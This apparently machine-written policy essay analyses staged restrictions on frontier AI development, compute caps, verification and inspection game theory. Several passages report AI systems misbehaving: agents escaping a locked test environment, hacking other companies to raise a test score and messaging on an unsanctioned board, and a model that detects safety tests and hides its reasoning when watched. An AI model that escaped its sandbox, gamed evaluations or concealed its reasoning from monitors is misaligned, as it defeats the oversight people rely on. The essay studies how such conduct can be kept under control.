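# Staged Restrictions on AI Development When a Halt Cannot Be Observed

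## What a halt would stop, and why compliance is hard to see

A halt in AI development, also called a pause, is a commitment to stop work that makes AI systems more capable. Existing systems may stay in use. A company can make this commitment alone or with others, and governments can write it into law or a treaty. Pacing is a milder measure in which developers keep improving their systems, but more slowly. A staged restriction is a limit that tightens or loosens in steps, with each step and its trigger agreed by the parties in advance.

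Most of the work that improves AI systems happens on computers that outsiders never see, so a rival company or government has little way of telling whether the work has stopped. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, international relations researcher Muhammad Amir bases his case against a pause on this problem. He doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without being able to confirm that Beijing was honouring it. He argues that a nuclear warhead programme needs rare materials and conspicuous facilities, whereas the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy, and inspectors cannot examine a model the way they examine a reactor. His argument is right about some parts of AI development but too strong for others.

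### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress has three main inputs. Compute is the calculations used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the techniques that keep thousands of chips working at once. Data is the text, images and worked problems the system learns from.

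More of one input can make up for less of another, so Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to cover all three. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if governments set a compute cap (a ceiling on the FLOP that may go into training one model) and left it unchanged for two years, a developer could then stay under the cap and build a model that would have required about nine times the cap at the start.

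The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example. Its developer reported that the full training took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million on better chips and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers, but even a much smaller gap would be a problem for an agreement that limited only chips.

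### Training, post-training and inference

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and developers track its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. In post-training, developers train the model further, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Inference means running the finished model, for customers or the company's own staff.

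Halting one of these stages can let most progress continue. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but pointed out, among other drawbacks, that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3.

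The blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's curve the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On this reading, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and nearly all the gains came from post-training. Pretraining began to improve again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a halt on post-training alone would not be safe either.

Inference can advance AI development even though running a model does not change it. In automated AI R&D, AI systems use inference to do the research that produces their successors. A halt that stopped all training but left inference unmonitored would not stop this research. Scher therefore lists monitoring inference for forbidden research as a possible check, though the draft treaty that Scher takes as a starting point would still let companies serve existing models to customers.

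People easily confuse a halt to releases with a halt to development. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, said in September 2026 that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Customers would notice at once if releases stopped, but they could not tell from this whether the company had stopped building. "Pacing" is looser still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expressly says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and the Washington think tank IFP proposes a version under which capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

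### What leaves a trace

Scher writes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. A large data center is a big building with a heavy power supply, so neighbours and suppliers have a chance to notice its construction, and it can be seen in satellite images. Smaller operations quickly become harder to detect.

Finished models can stay out of public view for months, even at closely watched companies. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), noted that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale. The same report included a remark by Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's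 models, and that most of those released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each, in many cases far less. Outsiders therefore misjudged even compute, which is supposed to be the visible input. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world cannot currently see what goes on inside AI companies.

Algorithmic research is even harder to see, and Barnett's study is the best attempt to estimate how much hardware it takes. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into earlier models their developers built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper, including side experiments. Barnett separately estimated hardware capacity, the number of operations per second the researchers' chips could perform. The two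 measures don't always rise together. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training over many chips, needed almost no total computation but took hardware equal to about 50 Nvidia H100s, the AI chip commonly used as a yardstick. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if regulators had limited everyone to eight H100s. About as many would have been possible under a cap on total operations set at the level OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. Eight H100s fit in a single server. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

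Barnett's estimate that half of all ideas fit in one server counts only published experiments. This leaves out failed experiments and often the later work showing that an idea still held up in a large model. Both omissions make research seem to need less compute than it did. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, and some would turn to ideas that need less of it. The sample also excludes closed companies and post-training. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median innovation would need around 1,000 H100s and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Because the estimate covers only ideas already found, it probably understates how much compute the next ones will need.

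A stronger reason to think some of this research would be visible is that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models. Scher cites industry practitioners who say this, as well as Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. Researchers therefore have to test a new method with a lot of compute to know whether it advances the frontier, and others may be able to see those tests. Researchers disagree about how tightly compute limits frontier research, and the answer is not publicly known.

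Together these findings suggest that a verifying body could detect the use of an idea even if it missed the discovery. This would help, but only to a degree, because untested ideas would accumulate during a halt and whoever broke it first could use them.

Researchers also leave traces. Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, few enough that a verifying body could keep track of many of them. Automated AI R&D would weaken this advantage, because anyone with the files can copy an AI system that does research, and copies are much harder to spot than people. However, close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of humans, which partly offsets this difficulty.

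### Who might break a halt, and how much others can know

Scher distinguishes three kinds of potential violator, and they pose quite different problems.

A state with a secret project has money, skilled security services and perhaps hidden data centers. It can afford to test ideas at full scale. Other governments may not suspect that the project exists, and they have to find it before they can check anything.

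A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, has the most expertise and is the least able to hide. Its location is public, and it generally obeys the law. But its compliance is hard to check because its permitted work resembles forbidden work, and the same staff and chips that serve customers could be running experiments.

A small independent group, such as a few academics who reject the agreement, has little compute, and Scher expects it to make slow progress unless it finds an entirely new approach. Foreign inspectors are at no particular disadvantage in detecting such a group, since its own government may know just as little about it. Criminal law is probably more effective than inspection against such groups. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

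The other variable is access. A government with no access has to rely on national technical means (such as its own satellites and signals intelligence), published research, and whatever models the other side chooses to release. Finding no sign of development is then very weak evidence of compliance, because an honest halt and a well-run secret project would look much alike.

Inspectors with access only to declared sites, the facilities a party has reported to the verifying body, may be able to show that those facilities follow the rules. But they cannot rule out violations at covert sites, and a party that planned to cheat would be unlikely to do so at a site it had opened to inspectors.

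Having access without knowing whether it is complete is the most favourable of these positions and the easiest to misread. Inspectors might have desks inside a company, or the right to enter any building in a country, and still be unable to prove that they had seen everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever used it. Such a right may deter cheating, but it produces no evidence until someone uses it. A sensible restriction would depend on an estimate of how large a violation inspectors could have missed.

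### Why the question became practical in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The public knows of this small-scale halt through Altman's statement.

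A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures at one early count and more than 1,300 by IFP's. Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei were among the signers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the letter as a request for tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" do not exist. IFP examined the letter's reasoning and found empirical support for the claim that companies are rapidly automating AI research. It judged the evidence on the resulting dangers, and on pacing as the answer to them, mostly qualitative.

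Amodei went further on September 12 and called for a slowdown, beginning with placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Musk answered "Dario is right", Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

The US government opposed a slowdown. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected an attempt to use regulation to lock out newer competitors. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes his objection that a company frightened by its own unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true, but a company that does so has no way of knowing whether its rivals have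 followed.

China's response was less direct, and its public objection was to containment. Amodei had called for continued limits on chip sales to China along with a slowdown. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" without addressing the pace of development itself, and the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times that reported these reactions, also mentions a recent article in which China's minister of state security urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

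Anyone who drafts a restriction when compliance is hard to observe has to decide what to restrict, knowing that the activities easiest to observe may not be the most dangerous. They also have to set the limit far enough below the danger point that others have time to notice a violation before it does serious harm. Finally, they have to decide how long the restriction should last. It might never end if it has to stay in place until verification is complete, but with a fixed expiry date it could end while the danger remains.

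## Which activities to restrict, and in what order

### The parts of a staged restriction

Anyone drafting a staged restriction has to specify five things. The first two are the activity to limit, such as training new models, and the level of the limit, such as a number of FLOP. The third is a trigger, the event or measurement that moves the limit to its next level, and the fourth is who decides when the trigger has occurred. The fifth is a default, the rule that applies when that decision-maker lacks the information to judge. Most drafters specify the activity and the level in detail but say little about the default, even though the decision-maker will usually lack information when compliance is hard to observe.

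*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, withholds it from customers and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume once they meet safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, in which developers could pause under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or obey a law.

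Alaga and Schuett did not define what counts as failing, and called doing so one of the most difficult parts of the scheme. A pause is so disruptive that the bar should be high, but a high bar lets some dangerous models through. They cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Experts can easily agree to this when nobody has to say how dangerous is sufficient. The scheme also monitored developers only if they volunteered.

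OpenAI's release of its model Astra in 2026 shows why the default matters when a model's safety is uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Astra could tell around half the time that it was in a safety test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

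How strict a limit is by default depends on who carries the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two positions. Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, which lets work continue until someone has that proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety before work can continue. But *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, Miotti and Wasil's rule would amount to a halt at the frontier.

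### How dangerous each activity is, and how visible

Large training runs produce the most capable models and are also the easiest activity to detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated that a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips performs $10^{24}$ FLOP in a little over a day. One hundred H100s need about 117 days, and 16 need two years. A developer who wants to finish a large run quickly therefore needs a facility big enough for satellites to find.

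Stockpiled chips are harmless while idle, but they determine how fast a violator could progress. Governments can trace most of them through manufacturers' sales records. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China.

Post-training is at least as dangerous as pretraining, given how much of the recent progress came from it. It is also much harder to detect, because it can run on the same chips that serve customers. IFP notes that outsiders still poorly understand how more reinforcement learning translates into more capability, so a regulator would not know where to set a cap.

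Research can undermine every other limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They would therefore ban research that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification, though they concede that such bans are normally a bad idea. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in permitted medium-sized training runs.

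Amodei worries most about autonomous work by AI agents. He wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The July incident at OpenAI gives an idea of the scale on which agents can act. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. A company can record this kind of work in its logs, but outsiders see almost none of it. IFP points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

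Internal use of an unreleased model is dangerous mainly because the newest model is usually the best available research assistant for building the next one. A rule against letting a model work on its successor is simple to state, but only someone with access to the company's records could check whether the company complied.

The activities most likely to speed up AI development are the ones that outsiders see least. Drafters who restrict only what they can check will miss AI agents and companies' internal use of AI, but if they restrict these first, they will have almost no evidence of compliance until someone can inspect the companies from inside.

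### Designs that start from compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a halt, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce two thresholds for training compute. The coalition would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

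These numbers are low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times the prohibited level. Scholefield and colleagues found that other proposals for international agreements set thresholds from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses $10^{25}$, and President Biden's executive order on AI used $10^{26}$. Scher and colleagues chose low numbers because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and they consider a cap that is too high far worse than one that is too low.

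The coalition would find the chips in order of cluster size, largest first. Authorities would begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and those down to 16 in the second year. A few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so most chips would be monitored early. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body could adjust the thresholds and definitions, subject to the council's veto.

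Scher and colleagues also sketch how the world might get there, in six stages that they present as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation:

1. The two governments declare principles, start tracking chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking chip use.
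4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They build superintelligence with the solutions in place.

The prohibition comes only at the fourth of the six stages. Governments advance from one stage to the next when they have the political will, and no measurement triggers the move. The stages are therefore a plan for building an agreement, and they leave open what should happen if AI develops faster than the negotiations proceed.

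Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty in which crossing a compute threshold leads to an examination instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test models, would set and revise the threshold. They would test each model above it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused. Other auditors would examine the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used.

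This stops less of the useful work than a flat prohibition would, but it requires governments to trust each other more. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only models built in its own country, so other governments would have to accept its results. An American government that doubts China's word about a halt would also doubt a Chinese test report.

### Designs that start from what models can do

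Amodei published a three-step plan in September 2026. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, much like the bank supervisors who work inside some of the banks they oversee. Next, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

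The middle step has a legal problem. Holland & Knight suggest that it could consist of checkpoints, where a model that shows a certain capability must pass set safety tests before its developer continues. But US courts may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a restriction of output. If they find that the agreement has no other purpose, it is illegal, however strong the safety argument for it. Amodei acknowledges the obstacle and asks for government support. He also wants companies to set standards together voluntarily while legislation catches up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Agreeing on testing methods would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on speed.

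Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
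- Government bodies or accredited third parties test and audit models, and an authority can block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Developers admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to improve its successors.
- Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety and security standards, or the authority can stop their training or deployment.

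The outline covers internal use and AI-run research, which a compute cap does not restrict. It gives much less detail on who would judge the evidence. thezvi supports the principles but asks who would audit the risk assessments, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company could not easily game.

Critics accuse the plan of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, but they mean different things by this. One group expects rules that are too heavy for newcomers. Sacks had raised that suspicion in September. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argued that rules written around companies with large legal teams would "close the club behind them", in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). China's Global Times complained of "regulatory monopolies", as quoted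 in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The complaint has some force for a challenger about to reach the frontier, but little for a small company, which the rules would not cover.

The other group expects the rules to be too light on the incumbents, and it has better evidence. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay but said that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei's outline would instead leave states free to pass stricter laws and give the authority wider powers. He has promised to make passing such legislation a priority, so the bills that Anthropic's lobbyists support in 2027 should show whether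 this group was right.

Letting a single official decide creates another risk of capture. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi examined the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill with an emergency shutdown power. The bill would give enforcement to one under secretary in the Commerce Department and permanently override state laws, so nobody else could enforce it if that official had no interest in doing so.

IFP starts with the narrowest target, automated AI R&D. Under its August 2026 plan, experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and compute into serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make further automation safer. IFP does not think current evidence justifies this, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the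 US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines now. These would cover the thresholds, the response to each, and how much human oversight automated research needs.

The plan costs little if the danger turns out to be small, because redirected chips keep earning money. It is also the hardest of the four designs to verify from outside. A rival could watch a data center run at full power and not know whether it was answering customers' questions or designing the next model. The proposed response is sensible, but IFP gives no figures for the thresholds, so the plan has no defined trigger until someone supplies them.

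### Checks first or limits first

People who want to slow AI down disagree about what should come first. Some would build transparency and verification first and add limits later. IFP takes this view, and Amodei's first step and the opening stages sketched by Scher and colleagues fit it. Others would impose crude limits at once and improve the checks afterwards.

The best argument for building the checks first is that a limit no one can check binds only those who would have obeyed it anyway. IFP wants any early measure to avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and to have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. Better information meets both conditions. It also helps drafters avoid badly aimed limits, such as one on pretraining loss. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, adds that it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from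 a worse position. He expects policymakers to turn to a flawed mechanism in a crisis unless someone has worked out better ones beforehand.

The checks may come too late to prevent the danger. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can do catastrophic harm just by running, governments must control inference as well as training, which is far more intrusive. In the meantime, chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. Information also doesn't stop anything by itself, as Astra's testers found. In Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI likewise complains that nothing in the November outline would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

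Those who want limits first argue that no one knows where the danger begins. Westover compares case-by-case approval to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines the same drive in thick fog and concludes that slowing down is not enough. A crude limit requires little knowledge of the danger, because inspectors can count chips without understanding what a model might do.

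Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, proposes that the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a domestic slowdown would also hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

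In a related argument, Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should voluntarily adopt rough if-then rules early and revise them as they learn. This applies only partly to treaties, because a company can change its own policy whenever it likes, while amending the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would require consensus between the United States and China.

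Crude limits may also lead developers to move their effort from capped training runs into research and post-training, where outsiders see less. The side that complies may start to suspect that it is the only one complying. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which leaves little time for negotiations to succeed. They propose a joint agreement instead, as does *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Lifland's group for a US-Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* described Plan A as careful about cheating but a bit like a fairy tale in what it expects of world leaders.

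Whether to restrict an activity before or after improving the tools for checking compliance depends on the activity. Governments can already check a loose cap on very large training runs reasonably well, so waiting for better tools gains little. A ban on certain research or on agents' work would be close to an honour system until someone had access to the companies' records. It makes sense to cap large training runs at once, and to demand access to records early enough that limits on research and agents' work can follow.

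### An example ladder of four steps

The illustrative ladder below applies that reasoning to an agreement between several countries. Nobody has proposed it in this form. A panel of the countries' safety institutes decides when a trigger has occurred. Existing models stay in use throughout. "Capability research" means work intended to make future models more capable.

| Step | Limit | Evidence of compliance | Trigger for the next step | Cost if the trigger is a false alarm |
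|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new model takes more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, post-training included. Owners register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. | Chip sales records, satellite images and power use match the register. | Outside evaluators find that AI assistance speeds up a developer's progress by half or more. | Each new model starts helping with research some weeks later. |
| 2 | As step 1, and a new model does no capability research until outside testers have reported on it. | Embedded evaluators check logs of what the model did. | The testers report that they cannot tell whether a new model is safe. | Developers give up their largest planned models. |
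| 3 | The cap falls to $10^{25}$ FLOP. AI agents do no capability research without human approval of each experiment. Registration starts at 1,000 H100-equivalents. | Inspectors visit registered sites and compare logs with chip use. | A model trained under the cap matches the best model from before step 3. | Researchers stop useful work, and countries outside the agreement catch up. |
| 4 | A halt: the cap falls to $10^{24}$ FLOP, and listed research topics close. Registration starts at 100 H100-equivalents. | Inspectors count chips and interview researchers, and whistleblowers have protection. | No tighter step exists. A confirmed violation leads to sanctions or a ban on chip exports. | A wrongly accused country may leave the agreement. |

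Step 1 would barely slow anyone down, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fitted under its cap. Its purpose is to get the register built while little is at stake. Step 2 restricts the more dangerous activities, and Anthropic's recent conduct suggests how disruptive that might be. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A false alarm at Step 2 would waste some of a delay like this, but not all of it. False alarms would do much more harm at higher steps, so the panel should require stronger evidence there, such as the same result from two institutes working separately.

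Events in 2026 would already have set off the first two triggers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, and Astra's testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. The frontier would therefore be at step 3. A reader who finds that absurd should raise the triggers, but should also say, before the next test results come in, what finding would be alarming enough to set them off.

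The last part is the default. A country that cannot account for some of its chips gets 90 days to explain, and if it fails, its own limit moves up one step. The other countries stay where they are, because tightening everyone's limit would punish those who had opened their doors. Some gaps are too large to wait for. If $C$ is the cap, $r$ the training speed of one H100 and $T$ the time allowed for an explanation, the missing chips could reach the cap before the deadline once their number is at least

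$$N = \frac{C}{rT}.$$

The training times that Scher and colleagues give imply that $r$ is about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, and 90 days is about $7.8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds. $N$ is then roughly 13,000 chips under the cap in steps 1 and 2, 1,300 in step 3, and 130 in step 4. A country above that number moves up at once. Registration reaches smaller clusters as the cap falls because a stricter cap requires a more complete count of chips.

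When a government refuses inspectors access to a building, the panel counts as missing all the chips the building could power. Suppose the building has a 20-megawatt power supply. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the building could power at most about 28,000 of them. That exceeds the step 1 allowance of 13,000, so the country moves to step 2 the same day. Each refusal moves the country only one step, because 28,000 chips also exceed the allowance at every later step, and a single refusal could otherwise lead straight to a halt.

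The rule cannot stop work inside the locked building, but it can penalize secrecy through restrictions at the sites inspectors see, provided that the country values its work there. A government may also have an honest reason to refuse inspection, such as the building being a military facility. It should then be able to offer other evidence that the building holds fewer chips than its power supply allows.

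## Why a developer would keep a promise nobody can check

Any promise to stop, like a penalty for refusing inspection, works only if the party it binds has something to lose. Even when nobody can confirm compliance, a violator usually runs some risk of exposure. An engineer may talk, or a company may release a model that looks too good for the compute it admits to using. Whether that risk keeps a developer to its promise depends on how much it would gain by cheating and lose if exposed.

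### The inspection game

In the 1960s Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler devised a mathematical game about catching violations of arms control treaties. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) presents it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

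In the simplest version, $g$ is what a developer gains from a violation that nobody detects, $L$ is what it loses if somebody does, and $p$ is the chance of detection. Compliance counts as zero. On average, cheating is then worth

$$(1-p)g - pL,$$

which is no better than complying once

$$p \ge \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

Suppose a company would lose 30 units of whatever it values if it were caught cheating. If undetected cheating would gain it 10, a detection chance of 10/40, or 25 percent, is enough to deter it. If the gain would be 100, the chance has to reach 100/130, about 77 percent. Regulators could raise the penalty instead, but they would have to raise it tenfold, to 300, for a 25 percent chance to be enough again.

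Here $p$ is the chance that others recognize the violation in time to take away the gain, which is lower than the chance that an inspector visits. If an inspector visits the right building half the time and recognizes forbidden work on half of those visits, the chance of recognizing the violation is only 25 percent.

In Dresher's own version, the inspector has a few visits to spread over a longer period, and the other side can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) solves a general form of this game. If the inspector has one visit to use in two months, and the penalty for being caught is as large as the gain from an undetected violation, the inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of only one third. A higher probability would give the violator too good a chance of a second month without inspection. Even against this schedule, the violator can expect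 to get a third of the gain on average.

Maschler showed that an inspector does better by committing in advance to a probability of inspection. The other side then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain, whereas an inspector who trusts the other side and has made no commitment is tempted to skip inspections, which leads to some cheating. A body that verifies a halt should therefore announce how likely an inspection is, keep the dates secret, and never let a country learn that the year's inspections are over.

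### When the prize looks decisive

Some strategists think the prize in AI is far larger than in the 77 percent case. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence and dominate every rival. For a government that believes this, $g$ is so large that ordinary penalties hardly matter, and only near-certain detection would deter it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, reaches a similar result. In its model, two countries can get stuck in a race when the benefit of coming first exceeds the perceived risks, even though both would be better off if they stopped together.

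The prize shrinks if the violator also fears the technology. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. In the example above, a secret project would then have an 85 percent chance of winning 100 and a 15 percent chance of a disaster that also ruins the violator. If the violator counts that disaster as a loss of 500, then

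$$g = 0.85 \times 100 - 0.15 \times 500 = 10,$$

and a 25 percent chance of detection is enough again. If it counts the disaster as worse than about 567, it has no reason to cheat even when nobody is watching.

This assumes that the violator's own restraint would prevent the disaster. A government convinced that its rival is racing anyway may decide that it will face the danger regardless and might as well try to win. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both countries pause out of self-interest if they fear a loss of control enough. If they fear it somewhat less, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Countries that are nearly level tend to race, and a country that is behind may race because the leader has paused.

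Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising. They cite open letters and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But the few people who could order a secret project may not share the public's view.

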